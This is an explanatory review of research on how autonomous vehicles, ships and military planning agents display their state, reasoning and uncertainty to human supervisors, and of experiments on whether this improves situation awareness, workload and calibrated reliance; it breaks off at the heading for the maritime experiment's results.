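# How autonomous vehicles and ships show people their state and intentions, and whether it improves coordination

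## What transparency and shared situation awareness mean

Automation transparency is design that lets a person see what an automated system perceives, intends and expects, and why. "Intends" here means the goals and movements that the software has planned, and does not imply that it has a mind. Some researchers use the term agent transparency, where an agent is software that pursues goals with some independence. The subject grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and now concerns driverless cars, autonomous ships and unmanned military vehicles. These machines can move with nobody on board at the controls, but they still depend on the operators who supervise or advise them from a distance, and on the pedestrians, drivers, seafarers and emergency crews who have to act around them.

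Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped in a traffic lane, just short of cones that partly block the street. A remote operator looking at images from the car's cameras needs to know why it stopped and what it would do next if given approval. A pedestrian at the kerb needs to know whether it will stay still for the next few seconds. A police officer who wants the lane clear needs to know whether the car will respond to her hand signals and, if not, whom to call. Even if the operator's screen showed all this information, it would not help the pedestrian or the officer, because they cannot see it.

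### Situation awareness, alone and shared

The engineer Mica Endsley wrote the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American review of research on people working with AI, starts from her definition. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The taxi's operator reaches the first level by seeing the cones and a worker beside them, the second by understanding that a crew has closed part of the lane, and the third by expecting the worker to step back into it. An operator who sees every cone but thinks a crew left them behind by mistake fails at the second level.

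People who work together seldom need to understand everything about a situation in the same way. Endsley and Jones's 2001 definition, which the National Academies committee adopts, limits shared situation awareness to agreement on matters that the team members' tasks have in common. For a person and a vehicle, this means that the person's understanding of the situation matches the vehicle's model closely enough on the points where their actions depend on each other. The operator doesn't need the software's distance estimate to every parked car, but the two do need to agree on whether the gap beside the cones is open, because the operator's advice and the car's next movement both depend on it.

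Mismatches arise easily because, as the committee points out, people and AI systems gather information through different sensors and sources and interpret it with different mental models. A gap that looks wide on a video screen may be too narrow by the car's measurements, and the disagreement will go unnoticed unless the display shows it.

### Two opposite uses of "transparency"

Engineers use "transparency" for two nearly opposite aims, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". Seeing through a system means using it as if it were absent. If the signal delay is short and the picture is good enough, the operator of a distant robot arm feels present at the site and forgets the equipment in between. For seeing-into, the display instead draws attention to the automation,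 so that the person can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. From here on, "transparency" means only seeing-into.

The National Academies committee also separates display transparency, a real-time view of what a system is doing, from explainability, which gives the reasons for an action or recommendation, usually afterwards. The committee expects people under time pressure to rely on the real-time display, though an operator with thirty seconds to spare could use both. Explanations mostly improve people's general understanding for next time.

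### What to show: the SAT model and Lyons's alternative

Deciding that a display should be transparent leaves open what to put on it. The scheme that experimenters have used most is the SAT model, short for Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It sorts information about the machine into three levels that parallel Endsley's:

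- Level 1 shows the current state, goals and plans. The taxi is stationary, its destination is four streets away, and it proposes to pass the cones on the left.
- Level 2 shows the reasoning and the constraints behind it. The map has the lane open, the sensors detect cones across it, and the way round crosses a solid line that the software normally treats as a barrier.
- Level 3 shows projected outcomes and their uncertainty. Passing the cones would take about twenty seconds, and the worker's next movement is uncertain.

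Chen and colleagues' levels only loosely parallel Endsley's. Endsley's levels build on one another, since people cannot understand what they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues treat theirs as different aspects, and not every decision needs all of them. Someone short of time may do well enough with the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning. The pedestrian at the kerb needs only a reliable projection that the car won't move.

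Designers can often convey the software's reasoning without text. Chen and colleagues describe a map display on which the size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. A supervisor can then quickly see why the software has not chosen the nearest vehicle. Uncertainty is harder to show, because a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight even though the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities, but acknowledge that the research on the best format is unclear.

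Experimenters have also disagreed about which information belongs at which level of the model, according to an earlier review that van de Merwe and colleagues summarise. Two studies of "level 2 transparency" may therefore have tested different displays.

The main alternative comes from *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), written at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. In the half that is similar to SAT, a robot should convey its general purpose, its current task and progress, the principles it uses to analyse data, and its understanding of the environment. Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone that hovers over one spot. People who believe it is returning to base will suspect a fault, but they will wait if they know it is checking a victim for signs of life.

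The other half concerns the information the machine must have about the person, and must show that it has. Lyons divides this into a teamwork model (who is responsible for which task, and how much autonomy the machine currently has) and a model of the human's state, such as overload or fatigue. This half may be more useful to the police officer in the street, because a display of the taxi's route planning would not help her much, but a sign that the car has detected her hand signal would. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) later extended the SAT model to include transparency in both directions. Experiments have been slower to adopt the idea. Of the 17 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used SAT and one used Lyons's model.

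### Supervising, assisting and driving from a distance

The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote operation as monitoring, assistance or driving from beyond line of sight. Each job requires different information. In remote supervision, a person watches one or more autonomous systems and steps in when needed. In remote assistance, a person gives advice or information to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In remote driving, a person directly controls the vehicle's movement, so a fast, accurate picture of the road (the seeing-through kind of transparency) matters more than an explanation of the software's reasoning.

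Draft state rules in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguish the last two in much the same way. A remote assistant helps a vehicle continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary of automated driving, warns that "teleoperation", a common word for remote driving, has no consistent definition in the literature, so the term is best avoided.

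Waymo, the American robotaxi company, says its remote staff are assistants. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond to specific requests from the car's software and do not continuously monitor any vehicle, and the software can reject their advice. It does not always reject bad advice, as a case with a school bus in Austin showed. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, similarly said in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its specialists inform or advise the truck and do not operate it.

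The distinction is less clear in practice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that one Waymo group, the US-based Event Response Team, could move a stopped vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla told the senator's staff its operators can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. It is therefore safer to apply the three terms to what a person is doing at a given moment than to a whole company.

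People near the vehicle have no such screens and rely on what they can see and hear. Explicit communication is any signal designed to carry a message, such as an indicator, a horn or an external display. An external display is a light, text, symbol or sound on the outside of the vehicle, directed at other traffic. Researchers call these displays external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). Implicit communication is what others read from movement alone. Early, gentle braking suggests that a car will give way, and an early, large change of course lets the officer on another ship work out which side a vessel is going to pass on. A stopped car communicates very little implicitly, because it looks the same from the kerb whether it is giving way, waiting for a passenger, broken down or waiting for a remote assistant's answer.

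### The automation conundrum

Remote supervision has an inherent problem that Endsley named the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017): as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its supervisor becomes less aware of what is happening and less likely to take over successfully when needed. Improving the automation therefore makes failures rarer but leaves the supervisor less able to deal with those that remain.

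In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley traces the loss to several causes. People become less vigilant when there is seldom anything to find, and they check even less when they trust a system that usually works. Automation may also remove feedback they would get from doing the job by hand. They also process what they see less deeply when they are watching passively than when they are acting on it. As a result, supervisors are slow to detect a problem and then slow to work out what is going on.

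Remote assistance of the kind Waymo uses changes the problem but does not remove it. In February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously, so their vigilance cannot fade in the same way. But an assistant who receives a request has not seen the preceding minutes and must quickly build up all three levels of awareness from the display. If the software misclassifies a scene without detecting any difficulty, it sends no request. The ratio also works only if requests arrive at different times, which they did not when a blackout in San Francisco left many robotaxis needing help at once.

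### Why transparency might help, and why it might not

The hopeful argument is that much of the lost awareness comes from missing information, which a display can restore. If the screen shows what the software has detected and plans to do, the supervisor can compare this with the scene and doesn't have to infer or remember it. Van de Merwe and colleagues discuss this as a potential "free lunch", in which people would keep the benefits of automation with less of the conundrum.

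The opposing argument is that people have limited attention. Chen and colleagues themselves expected more information to increase workload unless designers combined it well or had the software do some of the calculation. The National Academies committee describes a debate in which some researchers go further, arguing that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system while it is working, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. Another concern is that explanations can make people trust a system more even when the explanations contain no meaningful new information, as happened in experiments the committee cites.

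The goal is therefore calibrated reliance, not more trust. Calibrated reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to increase with transparency, because a clear view of an unreliable system ought to lower it. They set out the possible outcomes roughly as follows.

| The system's proposal | What the person does | Outcome |
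|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse, from too little trust |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses correctly | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse, from too much trust |
| Wrong | Overrides it but chooses badly | Error |

So far, the evidence mostly suggests that transparency does not increase workload. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, only two found an increase, and the others that reported workload results found no effect or a reduction. Nine experiments measured situation awareness, with results that ranged from improvement to no effect.

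The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control room operators, which suggest that the details of the display matter a good deal. Operators' self-rated awareness did not change when the system reported only what equipment had failed, but it improved when spoken feedback also explained why. In the third experiment, the automation ran the whole plant, and separate screens showed its current step, alerts and history. Awareness did not improve with these screens, and operators detected fewer process deviations. The automation differed as well as the display, so the screens may not have caused this result, but more information did not guarantee better supervision.

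These results can't be assumed to hold for cars and ships. Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. None of the experiments concerned ships, and in the two on self-driving vehicles, participants only monitored the car and never had to intervene.

### How researchers measure awareness, workload and reliance

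The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions about the scene, such as where the nearest vehicle is, what the automation is trying to do and where it will be in a minute. The experimenter then checks the answers against the true state of the simulation and scores each of Endsley's levels. In a simpler method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate their own awareness. In one experiment reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores, possibly because SART reflects people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

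Most researchers measure mental workload with rating scales, most often the NASA Task Load Index, on which participants score a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Some add eye-tracking, since longer fixations on a display can indicate more processing. Ratings need some interpretation. In one of the two studies that found higher workload, the increase came mainly from the physical demand scale, and the researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort.

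Reliance can be measured from behaviour. The experimenter deliberately makes some of the automation's proposals wrong, as in the IMPACT experiments on plans for unmanned vehicles, and counts correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. Overall accuracy can hide uncritical approval. If eight proposals in ten are right, a participant who approves everything without looking scores 80 percent, accepting every good proposal but rejecting none of the bad ones. A display that only made people more trusting would push them towards approving everything, while one that improved their judgement should increase correct rejections without reducing correct acceptances.

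## The IMPACT experiments: an agent proposes plans for unmanned vehicles

IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) was a US Department of Defense project on managing mixed groups of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any kind. Software proposed the plans, and a person decided which to use. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, operators chose from "plays", templates such as scouting a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles, and one aim was to develop an agent that could recommend a play. Researchers tested a simulated version of this agent with college students.

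### How a mission ran

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, gave each participant a base to defend. A mission went like this:

1. The participant watched the positions and status of the vehicles while four messages arrived. These were patrol reports, updates on the vehicles or intelligence from the commander, and only two of them mattered for the task.
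2. The mission objective appeared.
3. The agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice.
4. The participant compared the plans on speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, checked them against the messages and the commander's intent, and either accepted Plan A or rejected it in favour of Plan B.

Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, 24 in all. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was the wrong choice because it did not reflect outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Bhaskara (2017) notes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, that the supporting information on the display was always accurate.

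Transparency has a good chance of helping with errors of this kind. Suppose the agent recommends Plan A because its boat arrives sooner, but the participant has received a message that staying unseen matters more than speed. A participant who can see that the agent chose the plan for its speed has a clear reason to reject it. If the agent had instead misread its sensors, its stated reasons would contain the same mistake, and the participant would find it harder to catch.

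### What the screen showed at each SAT level

The simplest display, level 1 of the SAT model, showed only the plan, in a line such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat".

For level 2, Mercado and colleagues added a text box on the factors behind the recommendation: speed, coverage, capabilities, the environment and how well each vehicle suited the job. They also added a round graphic called a sprocket, which had a wedge for each factor. The wedges varied in size and colour.

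The fullest display added level 3, mainly by marking what was uncertain. It made a wedge or a vehicle icon see-through and gave the reason in a line of text, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

### What the first experiment found

Bhaskara's review gives the following rates. The figures for the plan-only display come from subtracting the reported gains.

| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected |
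|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the agent's reasons helped with both good and bad plans. Also showing uncertainty made no reliable difference when the plan was good, but it raised correct rejections of bad plans by another 14 points.

With five good plans and three bad ones in every eight, these rates give roughly 68, 80 and 86 percent correct decisions overall. Approving every plan would have scored 62.5 percent, so participants using the plan-only display did only slightly better than that. These estimates are coarse because each participant saw just three bad plans per display, so a gain of 14 points amounts to less than half a bad plan per person.

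Later experiments report the same kind of result with two numbers from signal detection theory, a way of separating how well people tell good from bad from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of good plans a person accepts and F the share of bad plans the person accepts. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Then

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
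- bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and zero means none. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting. For the averages in the table, the formulas give a d′ of about 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1 for the three displays, and a c of about −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2. So participants got better at telling the plans apart, as calibrated reliance requires, and did not simply become more inclined to accept them.

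Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time, workload ratings or objective workload measures alongside this gain.

Participants' trust in how the agent analysed information was about the same with all three displays. They trusted its suggestions and decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, even though they also rejected more of its bad plans. One explanation in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* is that people come to trust a less reliable system when it shows which of its estimates are uncertain, because they can then rely on it to flag its limits.

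### Separating predictions from uncertainty

The fullest display in the first experiment combined predictions with a statement of what was uncertain. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up with three displays. The first showed the plan with reasons, the second added predictions, and the third also added uncertainty. The researchers also moved the transparency information into its own area below the map, mostly as text and sliding scales.

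In one mission, the agent's reasons included that an aircraft called Hawk was the fastest available, and it predicted that Hawk would arrive first. In its uncertainty statement, the agent reported that the length of the search was unknown and that it was assuming the man would be found quickly. This is more useful than a bare warning because it gives the operator an assumption to check.

Participants again performed best with the fullest display, and their workload did not rise. They also had more trust in the agent's ability to analyse information. But this time they took longer to decide, probably because they had more to read.

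The follow-up supports the first experiment less than it seems to. It had no plan-only display, so it couldn't test whether showing reasons helps. According to Bhaskara's 2017 review, an early report of the study ranked the displays by correct acceptances but didn't give the statistics needed to tell whether the differences were reliable. In the same report, participants found the display that showed uncertainty the least usable of the three.

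Showing uncertainty also had little effect in a related US Army experiment with a robotic mule, a small ground robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched the robot through four versions of its display and answered questions whenever the simulation paused. Adding predicted outcomes helped them understand the robot's reasoning and predict its future state. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and the slight drop in trust was not statistically reliable. The results may differ from IMPACT's because IMPACT participants could act on the uncertainty, for example by switching to Plan B after reading that fog might slow a vehicle. The people watching the mule had no such decision to make.

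### The Australian experiments

Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021) built a similar task for the Australian military research programme. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a search, based on travel time, search time and fuel. Participants checked the proposal against set criteria.

Later papers describe the outcome differently. Van de Merwe and colleagues count it among the experiments in which transparency improved decisions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that greater transparency increased bias towards the aid, lowered correct rejections and reduced sensitivity. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) cites the experiment as a sign that level 3 projections may lead people to over-trust an unreliable agent. All three accounts could be true if the agent's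 reasons helped and its projections then undid some of the benefit. The experiment is weak evidence that each added SAT level makes people more discerning.

A group led from the University of Western Australia has since run a series of experiments with a version of this task. The participant chooses between two vehicles by comparing three scores: time to destination, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Lower is better on all three. The weights of the scores vary between missions. With weights of 80, 10 and 10 percent, one score matters far more than the others, but with 40, 40 and 20 the participant has to compare at least two. Rain and other conditions on a vehicle's path raise or lower its scores.

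Unlike the IMPACT agent, the Recommender in this task makes mistakes of its own, either leaving out a relevant condition or miscalculating a condition's effect. On the high-transparency display, bar graphs show which conditions the Recommender included and how much it added or subtracted for each, so an attentive participant can spot a missing symbol or a wrong number. The low-transparency display shows only how the Recommender weighted the scores.

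In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with each display, and the Recommender was right 75 percent of the time. High transparency improved accuracy, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. This label had no overall effect, although the students did use it. When confidence was lower, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. In signal detection terms, the label shifted their bias from mission to mission but did not improve their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell good advice from bad.

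This result qualifies the IMPACT experiments' apparent finding about uncertainty. A line about fog shows the operator which part of the plan to check, while a label such as "somewhat confident" only warns that something may be wrong. This difference could explain why showing uncertainty improved judgement in one case and only increased caution in the other, but these experiments did not compare the two kinds of display directly.

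High transparency can also make people more likely to accept advice without making them better at judging whether it is right. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested 73 students with a Recommender that was right 80 percent of the time. Correct acceptances rose from 88 percent with the low-transparency display to 92 percent with the high-transparency one. Correct rejections did not improve and were slightly less frequent on average. Sensitivity did not change, but bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, further towards agreeing with the Recommender.

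The researchers suggested that two features of the experiment might explain the lack of benefit. Students had six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, which may have made the display less useful, and the low- and high-transparency missions came in random order, which may have kept students from developing a consistent way to read the graphs. The researchers removed both features in a second experiment with 88 students. Across the two experiments, high transparency still did not improve accuracy, but it did reduce decision times.

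Tatasciore and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would use the extra information better if they could request it themselves. Students requested it on about 40 percent of missions, more often when they had rated the mission as difficult, but this did not improve their decisions. In each experiment, between a sixth and a quarter of the students never requested it.

### Wright's convoy experiments

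The clearest warning against adding more and more information comes from two experiments at the University of Central Florida, reported in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016). Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while answering messages from command and looking out for threats. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong. Wright treated accepting a wrong recommendation as a sign of complacency.

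She assigned each participant at random to one of three versions of RoboLeader's messages:

- **No reasons:** a change to the convoy's path is recommended.
- **Reasons:** the same, plus the cause, such as dense fog in the area.
- **Reasons and report time:** the same again, plus the age of the report, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but none about the proposed alternative. Those who saw the agent's reasons accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none. Participants who also saw the age of the report lost this benefit and behaved much like those who saw no reasons. Response time and workload did not differ between the groups.

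A report's age is relevant but hard to interpret. Fog seen an hour ago may have lifted or thickened, and the message didn't indicate which was more likely. Wright concluded that this ambiguity encouraged people to go along with the agent. Stowers and colleagues' display also showed people that something was unknown, but it named the assumption the agent had made, which an operator can judge more easily than a time stamp.

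The effect on trust was the opposite of that in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. Participants who saw the reasons alone trusted RoboLeader least and accepted the fewest wrong routes. Those who saw the ambiguous message trusted it most. Trust ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether people rely on an agent at the right times.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to complacency this time, presumably because people could compare the routes themselves. The ambiguous message again appeared to do harm. Participants performed worse and decided faster, which suggests that they had stopped trying to work out what it meant. Individual differences also mattered more than in the first experiment. People who had scored low on a questionnaire about their tendency to complacency outperformed those who had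 scored high, but only when the messages included reasons.

Wright compared the experiments and found that people rejected more of the agent's recommendations when they knew more about their surroundings, regardless of what the agent told them. A better view of the road may sometimes help a remote supervisor more than a better explanation of the software.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports a similar limit in a task where participants had to identify a hostile ship. Participants took time to read the aid's reasoning, but it did not make them more accurate. The researchers suggest that once the aid had pointed to a suspicious ship, people may already have been able to identify its behaviour well on their own, or that keeping track of the ships' past moves may have left them too little attention for the aid's reasoning.

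### What the pooled evidence shows

Individual experiments of this size can easily mislead, so several researchers have tried to combine them. Nine of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review came from military settings. The rest covered civil defence, aviation, cars, nuclear power and robotics. The benefits depended on what people had to do:

| The person's task | Experiments | General finding |
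|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, no change in workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, with exceptions |
| Only monitor | 6 | No clear pattern |

The favourable result for proposals is encouraging for IMPACT but not independent support, because both IMPACT experiments are among the six. The 17 also leave out Wright's convoy experiments, in which extra information made decisions worse. The review reports that no experiment found a decline in decision accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the later account of Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 results.

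Van de Merwe and colleagues did not calculate an average effect because the experiments reported their statistics too differently. Two other groups attempted a meta-analysis, which combines the measured effects of many studies into one estimate. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, set out to measure the benefits for use in models of human performance. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites their work and two narrative reviews as evidence that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without adding time or workload.

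Rajabiyazdi's analysis of ten studies, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because when studies differ a great deal in their tasks and displays, an average over ten of them can be too imprecise to rule out either a useful gain or no gain.

The Western Australian group's 2025 paper includes another pooled analysis, limited to experiments using the group's own vehicle task. Across those experiments, high transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions, reduced workload and raised trust, although the two newest experiments had shown no gain in accuracy. Because the tasks were nearly identical, the average is more trustworthy than one that combines studies of drones with studies of power stations, but it only describes how participants in one laboratory's studies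 respond to one family of displays.

The evidence favours showing an agent's reasons to a person who must accept or reject its proposals. The case for adding predictions and uncertainty is much weaker, partly because displays at the upper SAT levels differ so much. Mercado and colleagues' fullest display was mostly about uncertainty. The Western Australian display showed the calculated effect of rain on a score, but no uncertainty. Wright's longest message added the age of a report, which fits none of the three levels well. An average over "high transparency" therefore combines displays that have little in common except that they contain more than the lower-level displays.

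The results should also be read with caution because the participants were students who had trained for an hour or so. They may have leaned on explanations that an experienced operator would not need, or missed flaws that an expert would see at once. They could only choose between plans A and B, whereas the interface that the IMPACT project designed for trained military personnel also let users change the constraints behind a plan and ask for more of the agent's rationale. Culture may matter too. Chen describes an experiment in which transparency affected compliance differently among participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The Taiwanese participants were more inclined to accept recommendations from an agent that gave no reasons.

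### When more reliance does harm

Even a real improvement in accuracy can hide a loss of safety. If an agent is right in a share r of cases, the share of correct decisions is

rA + (1 − r)R

where A is the rate of correct acceptances and R the rate of correct rejections. Take an agent that is right 80 percent of the time, and a new display that raises correct acceptances by 4 points. Correct rejections could fall by 16 points before overall accuracy showed any decline. The trade would be a bad one wherever accepting a wrong plan costs more than rejecting a good one, as when the rejected plan means a slower search and the accepted one sends a vehicle into danger.

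The problem gets worse as agents become more reliable. At 95 percent reliability, the same 4-point gain would offset a 76-point fall in correct rejections. People also seem to check a reliable agent less carefully. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) found that high transparency helped participants reject bad advice from a less reliable aid, but did not stop them from accepting bad advice from a highly reliable one. They suspected that participants had not looked closely enough at the extra information.

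This is the automation conundrum again, and laboratory tasks like these measure it poorly because the agent is wrong so often. Mercado and colleagues' participants met a bad plan about once in every three missions, and those in the Western Australian experiments about once in every four or five, so they had frequent reminders to check. An operator who handled 50 proposals a day from an agent that was right 99 percent of the time would meet one bad proposal in 100, or about one every other day.

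## A ship's collision-avoidance display tested on 34 navigators

The students in the IMPACT experiments learned their task in about an hour, but ships' officers spend years learning to judge whether another vessel will come too close. Developers now want software to make that judgement on autonomous ships (officially Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS), which can operate to some degree without human control. A navigator on the bridge or ashore would supervise the software and take over if it handled an encounter badly. Koen van de Merwe of DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, and university colleagues designed a display for this supervisor and tested it on 34 navigators.

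### The rules for meeting another ship

The software has to follow the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. When two power-driven ships in sight of each other risk colliding, the rules distinguish three kinds of encounter:

- **Head-on:** the ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Each turns to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side, according to Steamship Mutual's *COLREGS Rule 15 Crossing Situation*, guidance from a ship insurer.
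- **Crossing:** the ship that has the other on its own starboard side keeps out of the way. As the wording in Cult of Sea's *Rule 15* makes clear, it should also avoid crossing ahead of the other ship if circumstances allow.
- **Overtaking:** one ship comes up on another from well behind, which *Head-on Situation*, a seamanship training text, defines as more than 22.5 degrees behind the line straight out from the other ship's side. The overtaking ship keeps clear.

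In a crossing or overtaking encounter, one ship, called the give-way ship, must keep clear. The other, the stand-on ship, holds its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict where it will be. But according to BoatUS, an American boat owners' association, the stand-on ship must also act once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can't prevent a collision alone. In a head-on encounter, both ships give way.

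### How close and how soon

Navigators judge the risk with two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance there will be between the ships if neither changes course or speed, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they have until then. Let r be the other ship's position relative to own ship (the navigator's term for the ship under their control), and let v be the other ship's velocity minus own ship's. After time t the distance between them is |r + vt|, which is smallest when

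- TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²
- CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

Suppose own ship is steering north at 12 knots, or 12 nautical miles an hour. Another ship is 4 miles east and 4 miles north of it, steering west at 9 knots. With east first and north second, the other ship's relative position is r = (4, 4) and its relative velocity is v = (−9, −12), so |v| is 15 knots. Then r·v = −84, and TCPA = 84/225 of an hour, or 22.4 minutes. At that moment the other ship is at (0.64, −0.48) relative to own ship, so the CPA is 0.8 miles.

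The other ship is on own ship's starboard side, so own ship must give way. If it did nothing, it would also cross about a mile ahead of the other ship, which the rule tells it to avoid. The natural response is to turn to starboard and pass behind, but the turn has to be large enough:

| Own ship's action now, at 12 knots | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes) | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
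| Keep course | 0.8 | 22.4 | Ahead |
| Turn 12° to starboard | 0.06 | 20.7 | Just ahead |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.0 | 18.3 | Behind |
| Turn 45° to starboard | 1.85 | 16.5 | Behind |

A 12-degree turn is in the right direction but would bring the ships within about 110 metres of each other. A supervisor who saw only "turning to starboard" might approve it. To judge the manoeuvre properly, they would need to see how large the turn is and where it would take the ship.

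### Deriving the layers

Van de Merwe and his colleagues first observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work to find out what a supervisor needs to know, according to his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. They did this for a goal-directed task analysis, which breaks a job into goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision depends on.

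The result was a long inventory with no order of priority. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues point out that showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor, while showing single items would hide the system's reasoning. They grouped the information by the four stages of a general model of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Their companion paper, *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023), lists the resulting layers as what the system perceived, how it reasoned, what it decided and what it plans to do.

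The display adds these layers in nearly the reverse of the order the software follows. A supervisor will probably first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision, so the most basic screen shows the decision and the planned actions. The next screen adds the analysis behind them, and the fullest adds the input data. For the crossing encounter above, with an assumed minimum CPA of one mile, the radar-style screen might show the following.

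| Layer | What the supervisor would see |
|---|---|
| Decision | The letters "GW", for give way |
| Planned actions | A turn of 45° to starboard at 12 knots, with own ship's track drawn for the next 18 minutes |
| Reasoning | The other ship in red because its CPA of 0.8 miles is below the minimum, labelled as a crossing motor vessel, and a marker around own ship showing where it has room to manoeuvre |
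| Perception | A circle around every detected object, its classification, and the status of each sensor |

The layers don't match the levels of the SAT model exactly. The decision and planned actions correspond to SAT level 1 and the reasoning to level 2. The planned track covers part of level 3 because it projects the ship's future position, but the published illustrations don't show how uncertain that projection is. Sensor status is more prominent in the layers than in SAT.

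Five navigators took part in the design workshops. In one workshop, two of them, with 5 and 19 years' experience, thought aloud while looking at five traffic situations with the layers added. The designers asked them to explain how the system would resolve each conflict, not how they would themselves. This matters because an experienced navigator can often give a good answer about what should happen without understanding the display.

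### Building the traffic situations

The researchers also built 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator. These included head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, and some situations with no collision risk. The navigator's own ship had to give way in some encounters and hold its course and speed in others, and the number of other ships and the closeness of land varied. Two licensed navigators then spent a day and a half classifying the situations, to check whether their answers matched what the designers had intended, and rating how realistic, complex and likely each one was.

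The study classed a situation as low-complexity if own ship could turn in any direction to avoid a collision, and as high-complexity if obstacles such as a buoy or another vessel ruled out some manoeuvres. If a fishing boat lay to starboard in the crossing example, the 45-degree turn might be impossible, and the software would have to slow the ship or do something less obvious.

To keep the comparison manageable, the designers also simplified the situations. Own ship was never in conflict with more than one other ship at a time, and there was no bad weather, technical failure or risk of running aground.

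### What the experiment found

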